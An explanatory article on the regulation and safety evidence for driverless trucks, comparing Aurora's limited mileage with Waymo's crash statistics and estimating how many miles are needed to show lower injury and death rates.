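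Driverless vehicles spread from mines to the Pilbara railway, then to oilfield roads and finally to highways. This order is consistent with developers starting where driving is easier, but it doesn't prove that was the reason, because private sites also have fewer traffic rules and their owners keep the savings. Any of these advantages could explain Kodiak's move to the oilfields.

Regulation affected where trucks could go and how quickly fleets could grow. Aurora's network reaches Phoenix but not California and its large container ports. A company with hundreds of trucks cannot keep someone near each one to put out warning triangles if it breaks down, as a company with one truck can. Different rules in each state also add work for a business whose customers want freight carried across the country.

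These restrictions will matter more as the technology improves. For now, Aurora can legally use far more roads than it has shown its trucks can handle. According to the company, most states already allow driverless trucks. In February 2026 it said that its ten routes would give it access to a market of 3.6 billion vehicle-miles a year, which is only about 1% of the distance covered by large American trucks if their annual total is about 330 billion miles.

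### What Waymo's figures show

Developers of driverless road vehicles often publish their mileage, and Waymo has enough to support a statistical argument about safety. According to the company's own analysis, reported by Fortune in November 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (430 million km) to June 2026.

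A result like this requires many miles of driving. Suppose human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles on the same streets. Over 270 million miles they would have had 1,080, and an 82% reduction would leave 194. With that many crashes, the estimated reduction would vary by chance only between about 79% and 85%.

The choice of human drivers for comparison is therefore a larger source of uncertainty than chance. The comparison must use people driving on similar roads at similar times, allow for minor crashes that people never report, and count crashes the same way for both groups. Waymo counts crashes involving its cars, whoever was at fault, so its figure is not directly comparable with Aurora's count of "attributed" collisions.

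Even 270 million miles of driving provide little evidence about deaths. At about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for all roads, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, which is too few to measure an 82% reduction.

Truck developers have much further to go. Aurora's slides cite federal data showing 5,900 deaths in large-truck crashes in 2022, or about 1.8 per 100 million miles at 330 billion miles a year. The table uses this rate and assumes 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. It also assumes a fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 59,000 miles a year, the average pace of the 34 trucks in the waiver period.

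| Event | Rate with human drivers | Distance without one needed to show a lower rate | Time for 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 0.5 per million miles | 6 million miles | About 6 months |
| Death | 1.8 per 100 million miles | 170 million miles | About 14 years |

Aurora's 440,000 miles are about 1/14 of the first distance and less than 1/380 of the second. At these rates, ordinary trucks would have about an 80% chance of driving 440,000 miles without an injury crash and a 99% chance of driving them without a death. If each truck drove 200,000 miles a year, as a driverless truck perhaps could, the 14 years would fall to about four.

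A truck company cannot use Waymo's record to fill this gap, because its trucks use different software and sensors. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* reports that Aurora has itself moved to a new truck with new hardware. Aurora must show how much of the evidence from its first 440,000 miles still applies to the new truck.

Highway trucking also poses different problems from city driving. Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets, where they meet many pedestrians and junctions but usually travel slowly. A 36-tonne truck at 65 mph has about 85 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 30 mph. It takes longer to stop, its trailer can swing out or roll over, and it needs more room to pull off the road. A system that is excellent at avoiding cyclists in a city could still detect a stopped car on a highway too late.

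Driverless trucks also have to be compared with a different group, professional truck drivers. They have more training than most motorists and drive much of their mileage on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile but often more severe. An 82% improvement over city motorists would not show how a driverless truck compares with professional truck drivers.

Aurora could make its record more useful without waiting for 170 million miles by publishing separate mileage for trucks with an observer and trucks with nobody on board, counting every collision regardless of blame, and reporting how often observers intervened. The intervention rate would be especially informative because interventions are probably much more common than crashes, and observers were on board for nearly all of the first 440,000 miles.
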